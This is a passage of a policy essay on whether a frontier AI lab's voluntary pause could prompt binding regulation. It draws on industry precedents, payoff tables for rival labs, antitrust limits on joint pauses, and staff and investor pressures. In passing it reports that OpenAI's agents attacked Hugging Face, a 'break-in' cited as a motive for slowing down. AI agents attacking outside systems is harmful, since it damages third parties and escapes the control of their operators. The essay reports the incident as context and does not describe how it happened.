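A company that already pays for a safety measure has reason to want its rivals to pay for it too. Suppose a measure costs each firm $2 billion a year, and a firm that adopts it alone also loses $3 billion a year in profit to rivals. A law requiring the measure of everyone would cost a firm that hasn't adopted it $2 billion a year, but a firm that has would gain $3 billion, because it already pays the $2 billion and would no longer lose profit to rivals. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, cite work by the economist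 Vincenzo Denicolò on firms that may even adopt costly measures to trigger tougher regulation and raise their rivals' costs.

A firm that restrains itself voluntarily can also stop doing so. In this example, dropping the measure would save it $5 billion, more than it would gain from the law. Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause in February 2026. A firm that is legally bound at home doesn't have this option, so it has a more consistent reason to want foreign rivals bound too.

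Restraint can also show officials that firms can afford to comply with a rule. A costly pause may make this less convincing, because the more it costs a lab, the more officials may expect a general rule to cost. The lab could answer that much of its loss comes from stopping alone. If every lab stopped, none would lose its position to the others, though all would still give up the revenue from stronger models.

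### How restraint can head off a law

Voluntary action also leaves people with less to campaign for. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) added this possibility to the economic theory of regulation. In its model, consumers must spend resources to organise politically, and firms can restrain themselves enough that consumers no longer think organising is worthwhile.

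For example, suppose the public would gain 10 from a strict law but lose 4 by running a successful campaign for it. If firms do nothing, the public campaigns and gains 6. If firms offer voluntary restraint worth 7, the law would add only 3, so the public doesn't campaign. It then gains 7 instead of 6, as long as the firms keep their word. If they abandon the restraint two years later, the public still has to start its campaign.

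Maxwell and colleagues tested part of this theory on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases when the threat grew. This shows that firms respond to political pressure. It is weaker evidence that the cuts prevented any laws, and some firms may have been more worried about boycotts.

Experiments can test more directly whether voluntary action reduces the demand for laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. The policies covered six environmental issues and included a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. Relatively modest voluntary programmes by firms made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, and the effect was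 strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

A pause by a single lab should therefore be less likely to head off a law than a voluntary agreement among all labs. The White House Accord, which all leading American developers joined, looks more like the programmes that had the largest effect. A unilateral pause also gives the public little of what a law would provide, since the other labs carry on. But the officials in the experiments responded to voluntary programmes too, so a lab can't assume that a gesture would satisfy only inattentive voters.

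In two studies, Dana and Nadler found that when companies announced practices such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs, support for laws requiring those practices could increase, though the effect depended on people's political orientation. One explanation they considered is that a company's decision makes people see the issue as one that needs regulation.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws much stricter than the voluntary programmes, whereas Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies were already doing. If that explains the difference, a lab's voluntary measures could increase support for a law that matches them but reduce support for a stricter one. For example, legislators might decide that Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in research is enough, and reject the longer wait that Amodei wants the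 law to require.

Even if a law eventually passes, voluntary action can postpone it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models how regulation, self-regulation and boycotts interact over time. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. A two-year delay does more damage in AI than in forestry because AI changes faster.

Much AI policy already depends on voluntary action. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists as examples an American risk management framework, a G7 code of conduct and the commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The study examines promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, using public information up to the end of 2024. They describe this as the first comprehensive analysis of those promises,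 so for more than a year the public had no systematic way to know whether the companies had kept them.

Most people say they want more than voluntary measures. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people choosing between packages of AI rules generally preferred public governance to private self-regulation and international rules to national ones. In the June poll by the AI Policy Institute, 65 per cent preferred required government review of the most capable models, and 22 per cent preferred voluntary review. Many Americans also distrust the rules that AI companies propose. In a poll reported in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43 per cent thought these rules were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

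These answers suggest that voluntary action on AI would satisfy fewer people than voluntary action on the environment. But people who prefer compulsory rules in the abstract may still stop pressing for them once a voluntary programme is in place, and none of these polls tested whether they would.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont is the best-known example of a company that came to support a ban on its own product. It was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and it asked for international limits on them well before it agreed to stop making them.

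| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warn that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer |
| 1975 | DuPont promises to stop production if credible evidence shows a danger to health |
| 1978 | The United States bans most uses of CFCs in aerosols |
| 1985 | British scientists report a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica |
| Late 1986 | DuPont supports worldwide limits on CFCs |
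| September 1987 | 24 countries sign the Montreal Protocol |
| 4 March 1988 | DuPont refuses a request from three senators to stop production |
| Mid-March 1988 | The Senate approves the Protocol; a scientific panel reports ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere |
| Late March 1988 | DuPont announces that it will phase out CFCs |
| September 1988 | The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls for a complete phase-out |
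| June 1990 | Parties to the Protocol agree to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000 |

DuPont's support for limits on CFCs may have made the treaty easier to agree. Montague's *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* (Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, 1986) put the company's share of world production at 20 to 25 per cent. It reported that a DuPont spokesman attributed its change of position to recent findings that CFCs destroy ozone and to the discovery of a 40 per cent drop in ozone over the South Pole each winter.

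But DuPont got a treaty without holding back first; it kept producing while it asked for rules that would bind everyone. In its position statement, it argued that only cooperation among countries would be effective, and it backed a United Nations protocol to limit emissions worldwide. It told Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to *Du Pont*, a highly critical case study of the company. DuPont's approach is closer to Anthropic's stated position on a joint pause than to the case for stopping alone.

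DuPont also had commercial reasons to want regulation. According to Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, the CFC patents expired in the 1940s, after which other firms could make the same chemicals. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that international regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers new and more profitable markets when CFCs were becoming less profitable. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, DuPont's executives realised that limits on supply would raise CFC prices and move customers to alternatives. The company could therefore profit from CFCs during their decline and from their replacements afterwards.

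The threat of American regulation added pressure for a treaty. The EPA had concluded in 1980 that CFCs were dangerous but had not acted. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued and won a settlement requiring the agency to make a decision on domestic production. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the Reagan administration knew American companies would be at a disadvantage if they alone had to give up CFCs. NRDC has an interest in stressing its own lawsuit, but Maxwell and Briscoe also list the threat of domestic regulation among the main influences on the treaty.

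DuPont's decision to stop production came six months after the Montreal Protocol, so it can't have caused the treaty. New evidence seems to have prompted the decision. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused the senators' request, but about three weeks later he told them the company would phase out CFCs. The Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* linked the change to a report from the week before, which found that CFCs were probably responsible for a 2.3 per cent thinning of the ozone layer between 1969 and 1986. Heckert gave no timetable, and DuPont was already selling substitutes for some uses, such as making foam packaging and cleaning electronic circuits.

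DuPont's decision to phase out CFCs may have later helped tighten the treaty. The original Protocol required countries to cut their use of CFCs by roughly half. In September 1988, EPA administrator Lee Thomas said for the first time that the United States and other nations must go further, as Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. By then, DuPont, the leading producer, had accepted that it could do without CFCs, which made a complete ban easier to defend. This is the best evidence the case offers proponents of a pause, but Thomas also had access to the scientific report that changed DuPont's mind. CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's business, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their revenue from AI models.

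### The scientists who paused genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. In a letter published in July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers around the world to voluntarily put off certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals. The scientists also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines.

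The NIH established the committee that October. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. The NIH issued guidelines based on these precautions in the summer of 1976, about two years after the letter.

This case fits the signalling argument better than DuPont's. The people who understood the technology stopped work they wanted to do before anyone had been hurt, and official rules followed. No accident occurred in between, so the rules are hard to explain without that restraint.

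The scientists had several advantages over a lab that stops alone. Like the bird flu researchers in 2012, they paused as a group, so none of them fell behind a rival who continued. Their letter also went to the NIH, which could act without Congress by attaching conditions to its grants. The pause was short and covered only certain experiments, and scientists then had a large part in writing the rules.

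The resulting rules were also narrower than a law, binding only researchers who received federal funding. Compliance was voluntary for private companies. Members of Congress introduced bills in 1977 that would have covered private research, but none passed. The guidelines may have made a law seem less necessary, as Maxwell and colleagues' theory would suggest. Many scientists also lobbied against the bills, and new experiments had made the technique look less dangerous.

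*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses Asilomar to argue that strict precautions need not hold back science, and notes that decades of research followed without a documented public health incident. That record could also mean the original fears were exaggerated. Either way, AI development today resembles the privately funded research that the NIH rules did not cover, because frontier labs pay for their own work.

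### Johnson & Johnson's recall of Tylenol

In late September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller made by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. Someone had opened packages in shops and added cyanide to the capsules. On 5 October the company recalled about 31 million bottles nationwide, at a cost of around $100 million. On 5 November the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a rule requiring tamper-resistant packaging for most medicines sold without a prescription. Six days later, Johnson & Johnson presented its new package, which had three seals.

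The deaths prompted both the recall and the rule that followed it. The FDA would have had strong reasons to act even if Johnson & Johnson had resisted, though the company's cooperation may have sped up the process. Johnson & Johnson also had good reason to want the same packaging requirement for its competitors, since it was going to pay for better seals anyway.

A second poisoning is a better test of whether regulators follow a company's lead. In February 1986 a woman in New York State died after taking a poisoned Tylenol capsule from a package that met the new standard. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling non-prescription capsules and offered solid caplets instead. The government did not ban capsules, so competitors could keep selling them. Companies could meet the 1982 standard by adding a seal, but a capsule ban would have forced Johnson & Johnson's competitors to give up a popular product,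 and the market leader's example wasn't enough to bring one about.

### The retreat from police facial recognition

The case most like a pause in AI comes from June 2020, when three technology companies stopped offering facial recognition to American police within four days. This happened during nationwide protests over the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition software. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of its Rekognition system, saying it hoped to give Congress time to pass suitable rules. On 11 June Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

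Congress passed no such law. Within weeks, members introduced a bill to halt federal use of facial recognition, and the House passed a policing bill that would have restricted its use in federal officers' cameras, but neither became law. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021. Clearview AI and other suppliers continued to sell facial recognition to police.

Some cities and states did restrict the technology. Two weeks after the companies' announcements, Boston banned city officials from using it. But San Francisco had passed a similar ban in 2019, so the local campaigns had started without the companies' help.

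The three companies did much of what a pausing lab might do. They were prominent, they acted almost together, and two of them explicitly asked for a federal law. But they gave up little, because police sales were a tiny part of their business and Microsoft said it had not been selling the technology to police departments. A proponent of a pause can therefore argue that the signal was weak. The companies' absence also gave police no reason to press for a law, because police could buy from other vendors.

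### How frontier AI compares

Five conditions could plausibly explain why rules followed in some of these cases and not in others.

| | CFCs | Recombinant DNA | Tylenol, 1982 | Facial recognition | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Ozone loss | None | Seven deaths | Some wrongful arrests | Break-ins, but no catastrophe |
| Available substitute | Partly ready | Safer versions of the experiments | Sealed packages | Other police methods | Existing models, for some uses |
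| Few producers | Yes | No, but one main funder | Several large firms | No | Yes, at the frontier |
| Existing regulator | EPA | NIH, as funder | FDA | None with clear authority | Weak in the United States |
| Foreign competition | Strong | Some | Little | Some | Strong |
| Federal result | Binding rules | Conditions on funding | Binding rule | No statute | Undecided |

The clearest difference between the cases that led to binding rules and those that didn't is whether a regulator already had the power to issue them. The EPA, the NIH and the FDA could all issue rules without a new law from Congress, while the companies that withdrew from police facial recognition were asking for a new law. Four well-known cases can't prove that this made the difference, but it fits the failure of the 1977 bills on recombinant DNA, which also needed Congress to pass them.

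Frontier AI is at a disadvantage here. In the United States, CAISI has no general power to stop a company from training or releasing models, and the federal bills of 2026 had not become law by early December. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, gives the European Commission powers over the most capable general-purpose models. A lab that paused could improve its chances of prompting binding rules by first asking for measures that officials can already take, such as safety conditions on the AI systems that governments buy.

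Visible harm is not always needed for binding rules. The NIH acted without any, though at the request of the researchers it funded. Visible harm probably matters more when rules would impose costs on companies that object. The break-in at Hugging Face gave officials an event to investigate, but it was much milder than the loss of control that proponents of a pause fear.

The largest difference from the CFC case may be that a lab that gives up stronger models has nothing equivalent to sell to customers who want them. DuPont could expect customers to buy its new chemicals once a treaty removed the old ones. The lab's position would be closer to DuPont's if it had developed a much safer way of training equally capable models, because a law requiring that method would help its sales. But observers would then have good reason to suspect a commercial motive.

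The small number of producers makes AI easier to regulate than most industries. A handful of American and Chinese companies train the strongest models, and an agreement among them would cover most of the frontier. The CFC industry was similarly concentrated, and the Montreal Protocol discouraged countries from staying out by restricting members' trade in CFCs with non-members. Binding rules are therefore possible despite foreign competition, but a national law prompted by one lab's pause would leave much of the problem unsolved.

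### The missing precedent

The most drastic proposal is for a frontier lab to close, and none of these companies or scientists went that far. DuPont kept making other chemicals, Johnson & Johnson brought Tylenol back, and the biologists returned to their experiments. Proponents have looked for a company that shut itself down to warn people about its own product and have found none, even in the tobacco industry.

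The closest example found was Patagonia, an outdoor clothing company. In 2022 its owners gave all its non-voting shares, 98 per cent of the company's stock, to a nonprofit that funds work on climate change. The owners gave up a fortune, but Patagonia continued to make and sell clothes, and nobody had to decide whether to believe a warning about its products. There is no record from which to estimate how governments would respond to a company that closed to give such a warning. Because a closure like this would be so unusual, it would be hard to ignore but easy to dismiss as irrational.

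## How rival developers respond to a pause

Even if a lab's pause persuaded officials, new rules would take months or years to arrive. Until then, rivals could choose to pause too, carry on as planned, or try to win the lab's customers by offering a stronger model and claiming to have solved the safety problem that prompted the pause. If rivals joined, the pause would achieve much of its purpose without a law, but the lab would find it harder to keep pausing if it lost customers to them.

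### When following makes sense

Suppose two labs lead the field. The table gives hypothetical payoffs to one of them, the rival, in billions of dollars. Commercially, the rival gains 10 if both labs keep building and 30 if only it does, and it loses 20 if only it stops. A worried rival also expects harm worth 40 if one lab keeps building and 50 if both do. An unworried rival expects no harm.

| Rival's choice | First lab carries on | First lab pauses |
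|---|---|---|
| Unworried rival carries on | 10 | 30 |
| Unworried rival pauses | −20 | 0 |
| Worried rival carries on | −40 | −10 |
| Worried rival pauses | −60 | 0 |

An unworried rival does better by continuing development whether or not the first lab pauses. A worried rival does better by copying the first lab. If the first lab continues, the rival's payoff is −40 for continuing and −60 for pausing. If the first lab pauses, the rival's payoff is 0 for pausing and −10 for continuing. Two worried labs may therefore race each other even though both would prefer that they both stop.

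If neither lab knows what the other will do, a worried lab has to estimate the chance, p, that the other will stop. Pausing is then worth −60(1 − p) on average, and carrying on is worth −10p − 40(1 − p), so pausing is better only if p is above two-thirds. When one lab visibly stops, the other no longer has to guess, so a pause could end the standoff if the rival expects it to last. If the rival thinks the first lab will probably resume in a few weeks, it has almost as much reason to carry on as before.

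Axios describes the race between labs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by continuing even after the other has stopped, so pausing first achieves nothing. Labs that say they would stop if the others did are instead describing an assurance game, in which pausing first can lead the others to stop.

A third lab makes joining the pause less attractive, even for a worried rival, because the least worried lab can keep all the others building. If the third lab keeps building, it isn't worth it for the rival to give up $30 billion to reduce the expected harm only from $50 billion to $40 billion.

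A pause might also make an unworried rival start to worry. But other labs test similar models themselves, so they rely less than the public does on a competitor's sacrifice as a sign of danger. They would probably want to see the evidence that led to the pause.

### Promises to stop if others stop

Several leaders of AI companies have made statements that fit the assurance game. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Anthropic made a similar conditional statement in June. Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would never stop.

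Sam Altman has been less specific. In July he said that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development, and that pacing was in everyone's interest. OpenAI's 2018 charter is more definite, committing the company to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A rival that paused would be less likely to come close, so the promise would be less likely to apply.

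A single lab's pause would not meet the other conditions either. Hassabis was asked about a pause that included every company and every country, and Anthropic's statement covers all developers at or near the frontier. A pause would still make these promises more awkward for the people who made them, since journalists could ask each of them why they had not paused too.

The open letter of March 2023 is a reason not to take statements of support for a pause at face value. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures, yet no lab paused. Elon Musk signed it in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company, xAI, which released its first chatbot that November.

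The people who make promises may also lose the power to keep them. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Hassabis moved to a strategic role as chairman in August 2026, while Google concentrated its AI leadership in California to compete harder. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times in November that "being at the frontier is priority zero", according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026).

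### What rivals did in 2026

OpenAI's rivals had an opportunity to join its 11-day training stop in September, but neither Anthropic nor Google publicly did so. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 about two days after the stop began, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon just before it ended. These were not necessarily attempts to take advantage of the stop, since companies prepare models for months and Anthropic may not yet have known that OpenAI had stopped.

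OpenAI also limited how much its rivals could gain. When it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it offered a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it presented as nearly as good. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #188* notes that Sol cost the same to use as Google's Argon. A lab that pauses training can keep some customers by cutting prices on its existing models, but only until rivals' new models are clearly better.

By the middle of November every leading developer was releasing models again. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol from OpenAI, Hydrogen and Neon from Google, and Qwen4 Max from the Chinese company Alibaba. Google said that Neon ranked first on an index of coding agents, which are also central to Anthropic's business. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reported that Kavukcuoglu thought early users had been willing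 to switch platforms for something that worked better. He gave no figures, but his remark suggests that a lab can't count on customers to stay loyal during a long pause.

Anthropic came closest to following OpenAI's pause. It disclosed in its October prospectus, a few weeks after OpenAI stopped, that it had decided to delay its next training run. But before OpenAI stopped, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He argued that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. An accident at one lab therefore seems to have influenced the head of another more than the pauses that followed it.

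Rivals have been quicker to match measures that let them keep building. For example, Altman soon matched Amodei's September promise of embedded evaluators. But Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR 33 days after that promise, while OpenAI took 65 days to announce its narrower agreements with Apollo and Transluce.

Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top", and one of his ways of encouraging it uses recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and the method suits practices that a company can adopt without giving up its competitive position. If researchers left a paused lab to work on stronger models elsewhere, rivals would instead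 see that a pause can drive researchers away.

#### Shared thresholds

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the company's proposal for how labs could slow down together. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct word a one-in-ten chance would score 10, and one that always gave it a one-in-five chance would score 5. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI published its own perplexity trend, asked other labs to do the same and proposed using the measure to pace development.

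Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Webtekno, a Turkish technology site, adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. A lab could also make its model much more capable through post-training while staying below a perplexity threshold.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in an essay on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. They proposed limits on how far superintelligent AI may exceed human intelligence, which society could relax as safety methods improve. Developers would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier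 lab should be willing to make the same commitment. Shared standards would keep cautious labs from falling behind, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

The essay may not have been a reply to Anthropic, since Pachocki had raised its central idea eight days earlier and it appeared on ChatGPT's fourth anniversary. It also left out most of what would make a shared limit work. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* ("OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI can surpass people") notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit would lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Amodei wants a law to settle such questions and OpenAI relies on agreement among labs, but neither proposed a halt.

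The essay supports one part of the argument for moving first. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its September pause as having a "real competitive cost" and said it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. A worried lab in the payoff table faces the same uncertainty. A pause verified by outsiders would reduce that uncertainty, but observers may misread an unverified one. Webtekno thought it unclear after 30 November whether OpenAI's September pause was still in effect, although training had resumed two months earlier.

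#### The other developers

The next table separates statements from stops. It counts a stop only if a company made it because a competitor had stopped.

| Developer | Words that match a rival's | Measures taken | Stops that followed a rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pledge on embedded evaluators; proposal for shared thresholds | Limited access for evaluators; published perplexity trend | None; its own stops followed accidents |
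| Anthropic | Conditional support for a joint pause | METR's access; 14-day wait; training delay | None clearly |
| Google | Hassabis's support for a universal pause; White House Accord | Human oversight of self-improvement, by its own account | None; four Gemini 4 models in the autumn |
| Meta | White House Accord; some employees signed the July letter | Commitments under the Accord | None known |
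| xAI, part of SpaceX | Musk's signature in 2023; White House Accord | Commitments under the Accord | None known |
| Chinese developers | No comparable pledge known | Not clear | None known |

Even if rivals adopt the same measures, those measures may mean different things at different companies. In his post on Amodei's second essay, Mowshowitz wrote that he didn't know how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He had the same worry about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google if they chose to game one.

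Chinese developers have the least reason to follow an American lab, since they would still face other American competitors. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett thought the danger of China catching up during a pause was probably exaggerated. They expected pauses to be too short for it to catch up, pointed to American controls on chip exports, and believed Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models because they feared the Communist Party's reaction. The last reason is weak now that Alibaba and others regularly release strong models. Amodei doesn't rely on China following. In his November essay, he asked Congress to pass three bills tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026).

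Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing. This plan limits the harm from misjudging China, but a single company can't carry it out because only governments can negotiate the deal.

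### Why rivals may be unable to agree

A lab that wants its rivals to pause too might try to arrange this before it stops, but American antitrust law makes such an arrangement risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, so it does not cover a lab that decides on its own to stop. But if several labs agree to stop developing products, a court could treat this as competitors agreeing to limit output. Felstead explains that courts usually condemn such agreements without considering the reasons for them.

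Even a court that considered the labs' reasons might reject safety as a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. Labs that lost a case could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to. European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition.

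Alaga and Schuett, who worked at GovAI, designed their scheme around tests for dangerous capabilities:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test each frontier model.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses work on similar models, restricts access to those already in use and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models too.
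4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the safeguards meet an agreed standard.

The scheme has four versions, which differ in who has the power to enforce a pause.

| Version | Who decides when work resumes | What enforces the pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Little |
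| Pausing agreement | The developers together | Penalties in a contract | High |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that all developers hire | The auditor | Lower, but still present |
| Pausing requirement | A regulator | Fines and legal powers | Largely none |

Alaga and Schuett prefer each of the other three versions to voluntary pausing. They consider a mutual auditor especially promising and think governments should eventually require pauses by law. They expect separate contracts with a third party to avoid the antitrust problem. Felstead is less confident, because one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. He also points out that notification, verification and penalties make a pause more effective but help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

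A unilateral pause is legally the safest option, but it doesn't oblige rivals to follow. They could do so lawfully if each decided independently, for example after reading the same published evidence of danger. Alaga and Schuett suggest that labs avoid discussing their plans to pause with one another. This gives a lab that pauses another reason to publish its evidence, since it can't safely negotiate dates and conditions with competitors in private.

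A developer that publicly offers to pause if its rivals do may run some antitrust risk. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that merely invite competitors to collude. In 2006 it settled such a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, which had told investment analysts on a call how it would end a price war if its rival cooperated. No court has decided whether the law would treat a pledge about AI safety like an offer about prices.

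Government support reduces the legal risk of coordinating but does not remove it. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need such support. Mowshowitz described the White House Accord later that month as giving labs the go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards. Agreeing on standards falls short of agreeing to stop, and the federal government's approval would not prevent states or private parties from suing. A law that required all developers to stop under specified conditions would largely solve the problem, because developers would be obeying the law rather than agreeing among themselves to stop.

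There are good reasons to keep some legal limits on joint pauses. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors, or a lagging one might do so to catch up. Developers could also keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, then make a sudden leap when it ended. Open testing and whistleblower protection would make such abuses harder but not prevent them all.

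### Whether the pausing lab would hold together

A lab's own staff and investors could end a pause even if its leaders wanted to continue it. Events at OpenAI in November 2023 show how much power they can have. After the board dismissed the CEO, Sam Altman, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days.

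Altman's removal was not an attempted pause, and the board never said it had acted to slow development. Employees had several reasons to object, including loyalty to Altman and a planned share sale that the crisis put at risk. If a popular chief executive ordered a pause and explained it well, staff loyalty might help keep the company together. But employees could still leave easily, because rivals would want to hire them. They would take their skills and some knowledge of the lab's methods with them, so rivals might advance faster than if the lab had kept going.

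A pause might persuade some employees to stay, such as those who share Jacob Coxon's worries. More than 1,200 people at AI companies eventually signed the July letter on pacing, but they acknowledged that competitive pressure prevents any single lab from slowing alone. Their support for a joint slowdown therefore doesn't show that they would accept a unilateral one, especially if it reduced the value of their shares.

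Alaga and Schuett thought developers could overcome investors' objections if the leading labs paused together, because investors would then have few better places to put their money. A lab that pauses alone lacks this protection. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and those investors can sell their shares and invest in Google's parent company instead.

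Anthropic's leaders have some protection from shareholders. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. It also warned in its prospectus that safety measures could reduce revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors, which would make it harder for shareholders to claim that it had misled them. The short November delay caused no visible investor revolt.

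Suppliers would be a harder problem in a long pause. Anthropic has promised to spend very large sums on computing, and it would have to keep paying, find other uses for the capacity or negotiate a way out. Google, a rival, also invests in Anthropic and is one of its main chip suppliers. If Anthropic gave up some of the capacity Google supplies, Google could use it to train Gemini.

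## Whether a lab that leaves the frontier keeps its policy influence

A lab that stays at the frontier can go on advising governments, and opponents of a pause argue that this influence is worth more than the signal it would send by stopping. The strength of their argument depends on where the influence comes from. A lab has at least six sources of influence, and a pause would affect them at different speeds. The table gives judgements for a lab that stops all capability work but keeps selling its existing models. These judgements are rough because no frontier lab has done this.

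| Source of influence | After three months | After a year or more | Could a pause increase it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the newest systems | Nearly intact | Largely out of date | Only if others share what they know |
| Products that governments use | Intact | Weaker as rivals' models improve | Unlikely |
| Money for lobbying and elections | Intact | Depends on remaining revenue | Unlikely |
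| Talent | Some capability researchers leave | Many may have left | Yes, among safety researchers |
| Power to set industry practice | Slightly weaker | Much weaker | Briefly, if rivals feel pressed to respond |
| Public trust | Possibly higher | Depends on whether the warning looks justified | Yes |

Government contracts would outlast the first months of a pause, but some contact with officials would end sooner. In June 2026 the US government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that rules on releasing new models then became one of the main subjects of AI lobbying. A lab with no new models to release has less to negotiate, and officials have less reason to call it. Supplying the government can also lead to conflict, as it did between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

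### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei's case for staying at the frontier rests on the "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy a lab's responsible practices to compete for recruits. Amodei says a lab can also reduce risk beyond its own models by publishing safety techniques for other companies to copy and by sharing detailed risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry.

He admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. He says the leading company can do more to improve other companies' practices, but adds in a footnote that, contrary to a common assumption, the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz uses this admission to argue that a lab that can improve industry practice from second place doesn't need to push the frontier forward and encourage everyone else to go faster. Mowshowitz also worries that job candidates may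 praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters to recruits.

The footnote weakens the case against a short pause, since a lab that slipped from first place to second would keep much of this influence. It applies less to a lab that stops capability work for good. Unlike a lab in second place, such a lab mostly no longer competes for the people its rivals want to hire, so rivals lose little by ignoring its practices. Other labs could still use its published safety techniques, but might doubt that methods tested only on older models would work on newer ones. Its risk analyses would also soon describe models that few people used.

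### What money buys

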